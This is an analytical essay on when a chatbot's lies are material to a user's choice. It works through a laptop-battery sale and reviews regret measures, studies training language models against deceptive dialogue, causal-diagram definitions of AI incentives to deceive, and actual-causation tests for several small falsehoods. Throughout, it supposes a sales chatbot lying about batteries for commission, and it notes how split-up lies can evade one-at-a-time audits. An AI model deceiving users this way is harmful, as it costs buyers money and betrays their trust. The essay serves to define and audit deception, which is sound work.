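"Nothing said" and "no conversation" are different comparisons, because a user can learn from a refusal to answer. Suppose Ana asks about the battery and the chatbot changes the subject. She thinks a seller with a new battery would dodge the question 10% of the time, and a seller with a worn one 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the battery is new falls from 0.7 to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.18), or 0.28, and she refuses to buy. The lie therefore leaves her 150 worse off than a dodged question would, but no worse off than if there had been no conversation.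 An analyst who uses silence as the comparison case has to specify whether the user notices the silence.

We can also remove only part of a conversation. This test uses an imagined observer who knows all the facts, wants what the user wants, and can erase anything the user has heard from the user's memory before they choose. A statement or set of statements is then deceptive if the observer would erase it. Erasing the whole conversation shows what the user would have chosen without it, and erasing one sentence isolates that sentence's effect.

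This test works badly when applied to one sentence at a time. Suppose a buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the battery is new, when it is actually worn. The chatbot falsely says that a technician replaced the battery and that it lasted ten hours in a test. Each lie doubles the buyer's odds that the battery is new, so the belief rises to 0.67 after one lie and 0.8 after both. The observer gains nothing by erasing only one lie, because the buyer still buys at 0.67. Only erasing both would save the 150. An auditor who checked each sentence separately would conclude that neither was material.

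A buyer who starts at 0.3 creates the opposite problem. Either lie alone raises the belief to 0.46 and both raise it to 0.63, so removing either would prevent the purchase. The auditor would attribute the full loss of 150 to each lie and report a total of 300, twice what the buyer lost. To avoid both errors, the auditor has to start with the loss from all the false statements together and treat dividing it among them as a separate problem.

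The observer would also erase some honest statements. If a chatbot truthfully mentions that a previous owner returned the laptop, a buyer may wrongly conclude that something is broken and pass up a good machine. Regret has the same weakness, because it measures only the effect on the listener. Mentioning the return may well create a false impression, but the speaker need not be at fault, and calling the speaker deceptive goes well beyond the word's usual meaning.

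### Comparison with a listener who sees through the bluff

Another option is to keep the speaker's words the same and change the listener. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study software agents that predict each other's behaviour by simulating each other's reasoning. An agent that reasons one level deeper than its opponent can predict what the opponent will infer from each move and exploit that inference.

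One of their games has twelve rounds. In each, a sender receives one unit of money and offers a share to a receiver. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver thinks that some senders choose their offers at random and that others try to keep as much as they can. Rejecting a low offer can push a self-interested sender to offer more, but it doesn't affect a random one, so the receiver does best to accept every offer from a random sender. A deeper-reasoning sender takes advantage of this by opening with a fairly high offer. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and keeps accepting them after the sender cuts them sharply. On average, the sender keeps between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on how much the sender insists on keeping.

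Alon and colleagues define the victim's regret by comparing what the victim did with what they would have done if they could "see through the bluff". They subtract in the same order as the printed 2024 formula but treat a negative number as the victim's loss, so their formula and explanation agree. Regret is one of their four conditions for deception. The deceiver must also do at least as well by deceiving as by any other policy, make the victim find a falsehood more probable than the truth, and reason more deeply than the victim, which keeps the victim from detecting the trick. Under these conditions, an honest mistake by a chatbot wouldn't count as deception.

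In the game, a receiver who sees through the bluff learns the truth, because the sender is hiding what kind of sender it is. A laptop buyer who recognises a lie may learn much less. If Ana realised that the chatbot calls every battery new, she would ignore what it said, stay at 0.7 and buy anyway. Her loss would be zero, as it is when the comparison is with no conversation. But if the chatbot gave noticeably longer answers about worn batteries, a more perceptive Ana could work out the truth and save 150. This comparison can therefore give the same result as either of the others, depending on how much the user learns by recognising the deception.

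Victims can't calculate what they would have done with better reasoning, so Alon and colleagues substitute something victims can observe, the reward they received minus the reward they expected. This difference measures disappointment. A buyer who thinks the battery is 90% likely to be good expects to gain 75, and falls short by 225 if it turns out to be worn. The shortfall is the same whether the chatbot lied or honestly reported a 90% chance and the buyer was unlucky. Such bad luck should average out over many choices, but the measure still omits missed opportunities, because a buyer whom a false warning scares away from a good laptop expects 0, gets 0 and is never disappointed.

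### What people count as deception

In 2024, Abdulhai and colleagues checked these definitions against ordinary judgments. Fifty participants each read ten exchanges in each of three scenarios and rated how deceptive they were from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated two kinds of regret for each exchange. *Task regret* measures how much worse the listener's choice turned out than if they had acted on their prior. *Belief regret* uses the same formula but rewards accurate beliefs instead of good outcomes. The researchers then used a regression to combine the two into one score. The correlations with people's ratings were as follows, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship:

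| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Belief regret matched people's ratings better than task regret in every scenario. Adding task regret to belief regret helped least in the house sale, where it raised the share of variation in ratings explained (the squared correlation) from 45% to 49%. It raised the share from 6% to 14% for nutrition advice and from 14% to 23% for small talk, but most of the variation in those two scenarios remained unexplained. Some of the improvement may be automatic, because adding a second measure to a regression can't worsen its fit to the data used to build it.

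The study can't distinguish between people who judge deception by beliefs and people who judge it by choices but use a different comparison case. Task regret compares the listener with someone who had no conversation, so any lie like the one Ana heard scores zero. If participants rated such lies as highly deceptive, the correlation with task regret would fall even if they were thinking only about choices and comparing them with what the listener would have chosen if told the truth. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that people hardly care about choices.

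*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, doesn't settle the matter. Language models played both sides of conversations about a house showing, nutrition, a charity donation and the division of a set of items. Twenty annotators rated 60 of these dialogues, and the researchers compared the ratings with five automatic scores.

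| Score | What it measures | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further the listener's beliefs are from the facts at the end than at the start | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs move, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of the speaker's turns that a language model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of turns that a language model judges false | 0.609 |
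| Deception rating | A language model's average rating of each turn, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

The name "deceptive regret" is misleading. The score adds up the changes in the listener's beliefs from turn to turn, so it doesn't distinguish learning from being misled. It includes no reward and no comparison of outcomes, although the researchers cite the 2024 definition as its source. In one of their examples, a seller truthfully describes a house to a buyer who starts out wrong about two of its five features. The buyer's beliefs end up entirely correct. The seller scores −0.667 on belief misalignment, which is very low, but 2 on deceptive regret, which usually runs from 0 to 2.5.

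None of the five scores measures choice, so the high correlation for belief misalignment can't show that beliefs matter more than choices. That correlation, 0.788, also isn't clearly higher than those for the other scores. If each of the 60 dialogues counts as one data point, its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the correlation for deceptive regret.

The house, nutrition and charity dialogues also left out cases where a listener infers one feature from another, which would have been especially informative. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, leading the buyer to infer wrongly that it has many bedrooms too and waste a visit. Another seller falsely calls a small house big, and the buyer correctly infers that it has many bedrooms. The false statement improves the buyer's estimate of what they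 care about most. The researchers excluded such links between features because annotators would have found them hard to judge reliably. Without those links, more accurate information always helps a buyer who trusts the seller on average, so the accuracy of beliefs and the quality of choices rarely move in opposite directions. The 2024 paper had already raised the question of whether it is deception if a listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that bear on their choice.

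Belief misalignment has a problem similar to Ana's because it subtracts the listener's initial error, so a speaker who leaves a false belief alone gets no penalty. In the charity example, the donor falsely believes from the start that the charity has already helped 100 children, and the charity worker avoids the subject. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the dialogue's high score of 0.25 to omissions like this one. But their list of the donor's beliefs shows that the error was there before the worker wrote anything, so it can't have raised the score. A language model estimated these beliefs, and part of the increase comes from its estimate that the donor stopped believing in a planned community kitchen. That estimate looks like a mistake, since the worker had just spent most of the conversation describing the kitchen.

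The choice of measure matters in practice because developers can train models on it. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house-showing task with a penalty for belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. Its task success score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. A penalty based on task regret would not have discouraged the model from misleading buyers who would have come to the showing anyway.

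### When a lie undoes consent or seems excusable

Many philosophers hold that a lie defeats consent if it concerns something that matters to the person's decision, which is close to the materiality test. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, tested whether ordinary people agree. In one experiment, 604 participants each read one version of a story about a medical exam, a tattoo or a purchase. In the medical story, Brett volunteers as a patient for a demonstration because he wants to spend his time where it does the most good. In one version, the professor falsely says that the exam will teach the students something new. In the other, the professor says the exam will be of Brett's abdomen and then examines his ears.

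Participants recognised that the lie about teaching mattered more to Brett, but they thought it did less to undermine his consent than the lie about the body part. The other stories showed the same pattern. In the purchase story, a man buys an item only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item away. Participants saw more consent when the clerk lied about the points than when the clerk lied about which item he was buying. Sommers concludes that people judge consent by whether a lie concerns the essential nature of the act, not by how much the fact matters to the individual.

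A decision model reverses this verdict. Brett would presumably have stayed at home if he had known the students would learn nothing, but gone ahead with an ear exam, so only the lie about teaching changes his choice. But participants were judging consent, not deception, and could have thought the professor deceived Brett equally in both versions. In Sommers's other experiments, people disliked the liars and thought the lies were wrong while still saying the victims had consented. Anyone who surveys users or language models about materiality should therefore ask about the decision directly, because a question about consent may measure something else. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, put questions of this kind to language models and found that they reproduced the human pattern.

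A false statement's effect on choices seems to matter more when people judge whether it is excusable than when they judge whether it is a lie. In *Community standards of deception*, the psychologist Emma Levine found that people consider deception ethical, and even want others to deceive them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. The business school Chicago Booth quotes a participant who would want an honest opinion of an outfit at home, with time to change, but not after arriving at the bar. The participant would presumably call a false compliment a lie in both places, but by the time they reach the bar, the truth could no longer change what they wear and would only spoil the evening.

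This supports using materiality to judge how serious a lie is, but it doesn't mean that a developer can safely decide which lies users would excuse. According to Chicago Booth, research by Levine and others includes many cases where the speaker thinks a lie is acceptable and the person lied to disagrees, although the two largely agree when the truth would clearly do unnecessary harm.

Belief currently has better support than choice as a measure of what people call deception, but none of these studies compared the person's choice with what they would have chosen knowing the truth. An experiment could do so with buyers like Ana. Participants would read about a lie told to someone who was already going to buy. In one version the truth would have stopped the purchase, and in the other it would not have. The lie, the false belief and the purchase would be the same in both. If participants rated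 the first version as more deceptive, their concept of deception would depend partly on whether the truth would have changed the choice.

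## Causal models: what the user would have chosen on seeing the truth

Ana, the buyer who starts out 70% confident in the battery, would have bought the laptop with or without the chatbot. If her choice is compared with what she would have done without the conversation, the lie therefore counts as immaterial, even though the truth would have saved her 150. To show that the lie mattered, an analyst has to work out what she would have done if she had seen the battery's condition. Causal models make this comparison exact. The analyst draws the decision as a diagram, adds an arrow that lets the user see the fact, and recalculates the user's choice.

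### The laptop case as a diagram

An *influence diagram* is a graph of facts, decisions and payoffs, with arrows that show what causes what and what each decision-maker can see. The diagram for Ana's case has one fact (the battery's condition), two decisions (the chatbot's statement and Ana's purchase) and two payoffs (Ana's, and the shop's commission on each sale).

An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the chooser sees that variable before choosing. One runs from the battery to the statement, because the chatbot can read the shop's records. Another runs from the statement to the purchase, because Ana reads what the chatbot writes. The other arrows show causes. The battery and the purchase both affect Ana's payoff, and the purchase affects the shop's. No arrow runs from the battery to the purchase, because Ana can't open the laptop and look.

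Researchers who use these diagrams give *material* a technical meaning. Shachter (2016), in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, uses it for whether observing something before a decision affects the choice and so improves it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call a fact material if deleting the arrow from it to the decision lowers the chooser's best attainable expected payoff. If we leave the chatbot out, seeing the battery would raise Ana's expected payoff from 25 to 70, so the battery is material to her. Materiality in this sense is the same as a positive value of information. It is a property of the fact, though, so a false statement about a material fact can still leave the choice unchanged, for example because nobody believes it.

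### Incentives to influence, signal and deceive

In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) use diagrams with several choosers to define when a speaker has an incentive to deceive a target. Each chooser has a *policy*, a rule for what to do given what they see. The definitions apply at a Nash equilibrium, where each policy is a *best response* to the others.

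In one such equilibrium for the laptop, the chatbot calls every battery new, and Ana's policy is to buy if she hears "new" and refuse if she hears "worn". She knows that the chatbot always says "new", so hearing it leaves her belief at 0.7, and buying is still best. The chatbot makes every sale, so it can't do better either.

The speaker has an *incentive to influence* a decision if the speaker has an inferior policy that would have changed the decision under every best response by the target. If this chatbot were honest, Ana would buy only the laptops with new batteries instead of all of them. Honesty is an inferior policy for the chatbot because it loses the sale of every worn laptop, and it changes Ana's decision, so the chatbot has an incentive to influence her purchase.

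An *incentive to signal* a fact is an incentive to influence that disappears when the analyst adds an arrow from the fact to the target's decision, so that the target sees the fact before deciding. If Ana could see the battery, she would buy the good laptops and refuse the others whatever the chatbot said. The chatbot therefore influences her only because she can't see the battery.

An *incentive to deceive* requires an incentive to signal and one more thing, that the target would act differently on seeing the fact. Write *D* for the target's decision at the equilibrium, and *D*⁺ for the decision in the model with the added arrow, where the speaker keeps the same policy and the target best responds to it. The condition is that

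*D* ≠ *D*⁺ for every such best response.

At the equilibrium, Ana buys every laptop. With the arrow that lets her see each battery's condition, she would refuse the 30% with worn batteries, so the chatbot has an incentive to deceive her. The lie therefore no longer counts as neutral, as it did when the baseline was no conversation.

This last condition requires that the user would have chosen differently knowing the truth, so the definition of deception includes materiality. If the chatbot lies about the year the shop opened, but Ana would buy the same laptops knowing the right year, the chatbot has no incentive to deceive her about it. The FTC's definition also includes materiality, but this one has no cut-off for it. Ward and colleagues treat two decisions as equal only if the probability that they differ is zero, so a lie that changes one purchase in a million meets the condition, just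 as a lie that changes every purchase does.

The definition doesn't mention beliefs or intentions, because people disagree about whether AI systems have them. As a result, it says an AI has an incentive to deceive in some cases that few people would call lying. In one example, an AI predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault and is rewarded only for accuracy. It reports the location in coordinates so precise that its human operator can't interpret them and has to guess. In another, an AI that always prefers to avoid a nuclear launch can withhold an intelligence report it hasn't seen. If an incoming attack is unlikely, the human won't launch without the report, so the AI withholds it.

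Everitt and colleagues have a narrower concept, the *instrumental control incentive*, which requires a path of arrows from the speaker's decision, through the thing it influences, to the speaker's own payoff. The shop's chatbot has such a path because Ana's purchase earns a commission, but the AI in the vault example doesn't, because it gains nothing from the operator's confusion. Ward and colleagues suggest using this difference to separate intentional deception from side effects. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a similar definition of intention, on which a system intends an outcome if another policy would serve it at least as well were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Intention doesn't affect materiality, since Ana's purchase is equally mistaken with or without it.

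### When the truth is best for the listener

Ward and colleagues call a policy *truthful* about a fact if a target who best responds to the policy acts as they would if they had seen the fact. The definition depends only on the target's behaviour, so a chatbot that calls new batteries "worn" and worn ones "new" is truthful to a buyer who knows it swaps the words.

They then prove that the target's expected payoff is highest when the speaker is truthful, if the speaker affects that payoff only through the target's choice. Ana expects 70 from an honest chatbot and 25 from the one that calls every battery new. The proof starts from the known result that free information can't hurt an ideal chooser, so the extra arrow can't leave Ana worse off. A truthful policy leads her to the same choices as the arrow would, and so to the same payoff.

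As printed, the proviso is statistical. Once we know what the target chose, the speaker's decision must provide no further information about the target's payoff. An honest chatbot can violate this condition. If Ana bought every laptop regardless of what the chatbot said, the word "worn" would still predict a loss, because the battery's condition affects both the statement and her payoff. The theorem needs a causal version of the proviso, in which changing the chatbot's words while holding Ana's choice fixed leaves her payoff the same.

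It also needs the fact in question to be the only useful thing the speaker could reveal. Suppose 90% of laptops have new batteries and, independently, half have sound screens. Buying is worth 100 if both parts are good and −150 otherwise. A chatbot that reports only on the battery can't raise the chance that both parts are good above 50%, so the buyer never buys and gets 0. If the chatbot reports only on the screen, the buyer buys whenever the screen is sound, with a 90% chance that the battery is also new, and gains 37.5 on average across all laptops. The buyer therefore does better with the screen chatbot, even though only the battery chatbot is truthful about the battery.

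The theorem also does not apply to truths that affect people directly, such as an honest opinion of someone's outfit when they are already at the bar.

### Testing the definition on real users

The most doubtful assumption for a chatbot is equilibrium, because it means that the user already knows how often the chatbot lies. In equilibrium, a buyer who starts at 0.5 knows that the chatbot calls every battery new, so the buyer stays at 0.5 and refuses. No statement can win a sale, so all the chatbot's policies are equally good and, under the definition, it has no incentive to influence or deceive the buyer. But a real buyer who trusts the same chatbot too much will buy, at an expected loss of 25, so the definition misses the case where a credulous user needs protection.

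An analyst can repair this by keeping the added arrow and replacing the target's best response with the response that users actually give. The test is then the same as the earlier test for a change in choice. In *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, Fritzen, Forney and colleagues model something closer to the credulous user. Their diagrams treat misinformation as a separate kind of action, which doesn't change the fact but fixes what another agent will see when investigating it. They find the best sequence of actions by searching a tree of possible moves that grows exponentially with the number of actions and agents.

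Even for ideal choosers, the verdict can depend on how they would have reacted to a statement they never hear. In a second equilibrium, the chatbot still calls every battery new and Ana still buys every laptop, but she would also have bought them if it had called the batteries worn. No statement can lose a sale here, so the chatbot has no incentive to deceive her. The two equilibria differ only in that hypothetical reaction, so an auditor can't tell them apart from a transcript.

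The definition also assumes that the speaker has only one channel of influence. Suppose the chatbot can also set a delivery charge. A charge of 200 would stop Ana buying a laptop even if she had seen that its battery was new, so the chatbot can still influence her purchase with the arrow in place. Under the definition, it then has no incentive to signal the battery's condition or to deceive her about it, even though it tells the same lie and she buys the same worn laptops. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two purposes of an influence like this without modelling beliefs explicitly. A shop shouldn't escape the test just because it can also offer a discount, and an auditor can prevent this by holding the charge fixed and varying only the statement.

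### What the arrows alone can rule out

All of these calculations need probabilities and payoffs. Some facts can be cleared without either, from the shape of the diagram. The method is to look for a path along which the fact could tell the chooser something about a payoff they can still affect. The arrows on the path can point either way, and three rules decide whether it is open:

- A fact in the middle of a causal chain blocks the path if the chooser already knows it.
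- A common cause of two things blocks the path between them if the chooser already knows it.
- A common effect of two things blocks the path between them *unless* the chooser knows it, or knows something it causes.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, a fact has no value of information under any probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram if every path is blocked given the choice itself and everything else the chooser sees. If a path is open, some probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram would give the fact a positive value, so no other test that uses only the diagram could correctly clear more facts.

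When every path is blocked, each action's expected payoff is the same whatever the fact is. A false belief about the fact then can't change which action is best, so it can't lower an ideal chooser's expected payoff. This result is strong because it holds for every user whose situation fits the diagram, even if the auditor doesn't know their payoffs.

A fact that seems irrelevant to a choice can still affect its payoff. For example, if older shops have more experienced technicians, who fit better batteries, then a causal path runs from the year a shop opened to the payoff of someone buying a laptop there. The path closes if the buyer can test the battery before paying, provided that the technicians' experience affects the payoff only through the battery.

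The rule about common effects helps identify lies that matter even though they are about something the user doesn't care about. Suppose the shop discounts a laptop if its battery is worn or its lid is scratched, and half the lids are scratched whatever the state of the battery. Ana doesn't care about scratches. Before she sees the price, learning that the lid is scratched wouldn't change her probability that the battery is new. Once she sees a discount, that probability falls from 0.7 to 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, and she should refuse. If the chatbot then says that the discount is for a scratch, her probability returns to 0.7 and she buys. If the claim is false, the battery must be worn, and she loses 150 because of the lie.

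An open path means only that a fact *could* matter. Researchers prove that it could by inventing a decision in which it does. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with a chooser who gets 1 for matching a coin and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. A real user's payoffs may look nothing like this, and the diagram doesn't show whether a fact's value is small or large. In *TSC*, for example, a diagram would have an open path from the chairmanship of TSC's board, through National's influence, to the quality of the deal. The U.S. Supreme Court could treat the chairmanship as adding little to what shareholders already knew, but the graphical test can rule out a fact only if it is worth exactly nothing.

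Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the criterion to people who make several decisions. The analyst deletes an arrow into a decision if it carries no information about any payoff that the decision can still affect, then checks again, because one deletion can make another arrow useless. For example, a buyer picks one of two inspection reports, reads it, and then decides whether to buy. If both reports cover only the paintwork, which doesn't affect the buyer's payoff, the analyst deletes the arrow from the report to the purchase. The choice of report then can't affect the payoff, so the analyst also deletes the arrow from "which report is more thorough" to that choice. A lie about the reports' thoroughness therefore can't lower this buyer's payoff. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result, and a fact can have value in some model that fits the diagram if and only if its arrow survives.

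That proof covers choosers who, at each decision, can find the best rule without knowing which rules they followed earlier. People who remember everything they saw and did meet this condition. It can fail for someone who forgets the start of a long chat, or for a company where one employee reads the contract and another signs it. Carey, Lee and Evans study such cases in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024). In one case, the first chooser sees how a coin landed and the second sees only the first chooser's action. Seeing that action is worth 0.5 to the second chooser, because the first can use it to pass on the coin's result. Carey, Lee and Evans proved that one condition of an existing test for forgetful choosers is necessary, but left open whether the test as a whole is complete.

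### Facts that move people without affecting their payoff

A chatbot falsely tells a buyer that a famous footballer uses this model of laptop. Assume that the footballer's choice of laptop is unrelated to its quality. Every path from the endorsement to the buyer's payoff is then blocked, so the graphical criterion classifies the lie as immaterial. But the buyer takes the endorsement as a sign of quality, raises their belief that the laptop is good from 0.5 to 0.65, and buys it. If the informed belief is 0.5, the decision loss is 25.

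The criterion is right about ideal choosers, but this buyer isn't one. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) say in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a related analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly because it assumes an agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same limitation, since a target who best responds would ignore the footballer.

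The analyst needs one diagram of how things really affect the buyer's payoff, to calculate the loss, and another of how the buyer *thinks* they do, to predict the choice. The lie about the footballer is harmless only if neither diagram has an open path.

Some buyers, however, may simply enjoy owning the same laptop as a footballer. For them, the endorsement belongs in the first diagram, with an arrow to the payoff, and the lie leaves them worse off even if the battery is perfect. The FTC takes preferences as given, so it doesn't have to determine whether a preference reflects taste or error, but anyone calculating a loss does.

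### Several small falsehoods behind one choice

So far the analyst has added or removed one fact at a time. Suppose instead that a chatbot falsely tells a buyer that a technician replaced the battery, that it lasted ten hours in a test, that the previous owner rarely used it and that the manufacturer inspected it. The buyer's belief starts at 0.50, which is also the informed belief. Each of the four claims multiplies the odds by 1.18, raising the belief by about 0.04. The buyer ends at 0.66 and buys, for a decision loss of 25.

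With any one of these claims removed, the buyer's belief would have been 0.62, and the buyer would still have bought. Testing the claims one at a time would therefore show none of them to be material, as with the two lies about a worn battery in the previous section. But removing any two would have lowered the belief to 0.58, and the buyer would have refused.

Lawyers know this as a failure of the *but-for* test, under which one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) reviews a family of definitions meant to improve on this test. They define *actual causation*, or what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. All of them count every but-for cause as a cause, but they differ in what the analyst may change besides the candidate cause.

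The original 2001 definition and its 2005 update let the analyst apply the but-for test in an imagined situation where other things are different. If the chatbot had never mentioned the manufacturer, the belief would be 0.62. Also removing the claim about the technician would lower it to 0.58, and the buyer would no longer buy. The technician claim is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are the other three. To keep everything from counting as a cause, the definitions also require that the buyer still buys in the imagined situation when the technician claim is restored, as they do at 0.62.

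Halpern's modified definition is stricter. The analyst may hold other things at their actual values but may not change them. No single claim is a cause, because removing it while the other three remain doesn't change the choice. Each of the six possible pairs is a cause, because removing both claims changes the choice and removing only one does not. Each claim is therefore *part of a cause*.

*What caused what?* (2017) compares these definitions on an election with the same structure, in which all eleven voters choose the same candidate. It also offers an alternative account that, in threshold cases like this one, picks out a smallest set of votes sufficient for the result. Applied to the four claims, the approaches give these verdicts:

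| Approach | What caused the purchase |
|---|---|
| Remove one claim at a time | None of the claims |
| Original and updated definitions | Each claim |
| Modified definition | Each pair of claims |
| Smallest sufficient set | Three of the claims |

The last two rows differ because one counts the claims the chatbot would have had to leave out to lose the sale (two), and the other counts the claims it needed to make the sale (three). A developer who wants to know whether the falsehoods mattered can use either count. The choice of definition matters more for blame, and it remains disputed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) defends a rival definition based on sufficiency. It reports a single example where the rival and modified definitions give different results, and Halpern accepts that the modified definition is wrong in that case.

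Timing can also matter. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise. Suppose the buyer pays as soon as their belief passes 0.6, after the third claim, and the fourth claim arrives too late. If the chatbot had left out the first claim, the buyer would have read on to the fourth and bought anyway. The modified definition lets the analyst hold fixed the fact that the buyer didn't read the fourth claim before paying. With that fact fixed, removing the first claim leaves the buyer's belief at 0.58, so they refuse. Each of the first three claims is now a cause by itself, and the fourth isn't one.

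Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility, which can measure *how much* each claim contributed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. In the original case, where the buyer hears all four claims before choosing, one other claim must be removed before the sale depends on any given claim, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. These degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares of the loss. The degree also shrinks as a speaker adds more falsehoods than the sale requires, which matters when a system deliberately splits up a lie (the subject of a later section).

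The main difficulty with these tests is the amount of computation they need. Four claims have 15 non-empty subsets to test, but twenty have more than a million, and each test needs a prediction of what the user would have done. The formal definitions don't avoid this search. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) shows that deciding what counts as a cause under the updated definition is a problem of a kind that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems. Halpern's modified definition is easier than its predecessors, but Urbaniak and colleagues still describe exact methods as workable only for very small models.

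They propose sampling instead. Their method repeatedly picks candidate causes and a set of other things to hold fixed, checks whether the outcome persists with the candidates in place and changes without them, and averages the results into a score. Under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. But if only a few rare combinations reveal the effect, sampling can miss them, and finding them can take as much work as checking every combination. The method also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise, here a model of the user.

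Auditors can often avoid most of this work. If the claims' effects add up, as these four do, auditors can remove the claims one at a time, largest effect first, until the choice changes. This takes at most as many tests as there are claims. The shortcut fails when the effect of one lie depends on another, as with a forged certificate and a false claim that its issuer is reputable.

Removing all the false claims together is still the right first test, but it can't replace testing them separately, because the effects of lies can also cancel out. A chatbot might wrongly praise a laptop's worn battery and wrongly criticise its sound keyboard, so that the buyer turns the laptop down, as they would have if told the truth. Removing both lies doesn't change the buyer's choice, but removing only the lie about the keyboard leads them to buy a laptop with a worn battery.

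## What the test requires the speaker to know about the user

The calculations so far assumed full knowledge of the buyer's options, values and beliefs, and of how far they trusted the chatbot. A real shop's chatbot has only what the buyer typed and perhaps a record of past orders. It has to ask about, infer or assume the rest, and one wrong assumption can make a harmful falsehood look immaterial.

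A general list of important and unimportant facts can't replace knowledge of the user's decision. In *Quality and Quantity of Information Exchange*, van Rooy (2003) measures a question's relevance by its value of information for the listener's decision, which is the average gain over all the answers. Without a particular decision, few questions can be ranked this way. One question is at least as useful as another in every decision only if each complete answer to it also answers the other. "Which laptops have new batteries?" is therefore at least as useful as "Does this laptop have a new battery?", but a question about the battery can't be ranked above one about the year the shop opened, because somebody's decision might depend on the year.

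The average is important because the value of a single answer can mislead. In van Rooy's formula, an answer's value is the best expected utility after hearing it minus the best expected utility before. Ana, who is 70% confident that the battery is good, expects to gain 25 by buying. If she learns that it is worn, she refuses and gets 0, so the formula counts this bad news as a loss of 25, even though it saves her from losing 150. For an auditor scoring a single statement, the decision loss is a better measure because it applies the same probabilities to both choices.

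### How an error in each input changes the result

Suppose the shop's records show that half of a batch of laptops got new batteries, so the informed belief that a laptop's battery is new is 0.5. The chatbot tells a buyer without qualification that the battery is new. An analyst assumes that this buyer can only buy or refuse, gains 100 from a new battery and loses 150 from a worn one. The analyst also assumes that the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5, thinks the chatbot is 90% reliable, and will use the belief only once. Under these assumptions, the claim raises the buyer's belief to 0.9, the buyer buys, and the decision loss is 25. The table corrects one assumption at a time.

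| Input | Analyst's assumption | Truth about this buyer | Correct decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Buy or refuse | Could also rent, worth 30 whatever the battery | 55 |
| Values | Worn battery costs 150 | Costs 10, because the laptop stays plugged in | 0 |
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trust | 90% reliable | 55% reliable | 0 |
| Later decisions | None | Buys 12 laptops from the batch on the same answer | 300 |

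The analyst needs only rough estimates of the prior and the trust. With 90% trust, the claim leads to a purchase at any prior above about 0.14. The analyst can also replace both with a single estimate of how likely the buyer thinks a new battery is after hearing the claim. This works if the claim is compared with telling the truth. If it is compared with having no conversation, the analyst still needs the prior, because it determines whether the buyer would have bought anyway. In that case, the claim changes the choice only for priors between about 0.14 and 0.6.

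A rough idea of the buyer's values is also enough to predict the choice. The move from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the choice if the switching point lies between those figures, which happens when the buyer loses between one and nine times as much from a worn battery as they gain from a new one. The decision loss is much more sensitive to the buyer's exact values. If the buyer loses 300 from a worn battery instead of 150, the analyst still predicts the purchase correctly, but the decision loss is 100 instead of 25.

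A missing option can bias the result in either direction. The rental raises the loss in the table because the buyer now gives up something worth 30. But it also moves the switching point from 0.6 to 0.72, so a weaker claim that raised the belief only to 0.65 would no longer produce a sale. Whitmeyer gives an exact condition for when one extra option makes information more valuable, whatever the prior or the information. The option must be *refining*, meaning that it is best at some beliefs and replaces the same action at all of them. For a doctor choosing between a cast and no treatment, surgery is refining because it replaces only the cast, and only when the doctor is confident that the bone is displaced. The laptop rental isn't refining because it replaces refusal at low beliefs and purchase at slightly higher ones. At a prior of 0.5, the rental reduces the value of perfect information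 from 50 to 35.

The same condition determines the direction of the analyst's error. A refining option adds a convex function to the value function, so it can't reduce the decision loss from a given false impression. Suppose the shop offers a second laptop that adds 30 if the batteries are new and loses another 150 if they are worn. This offer appeals only to buyers who put the probability that the batteries are new above 0.83, and who would otherwise have bought one laptop. The misled buyer takes both, and the loss rises from 25 to 85. An analyst who overlooks a refining option can only underestimate the harm, so an auditor should look especially hard for options that appeal to people who are very confident in their beliefs.

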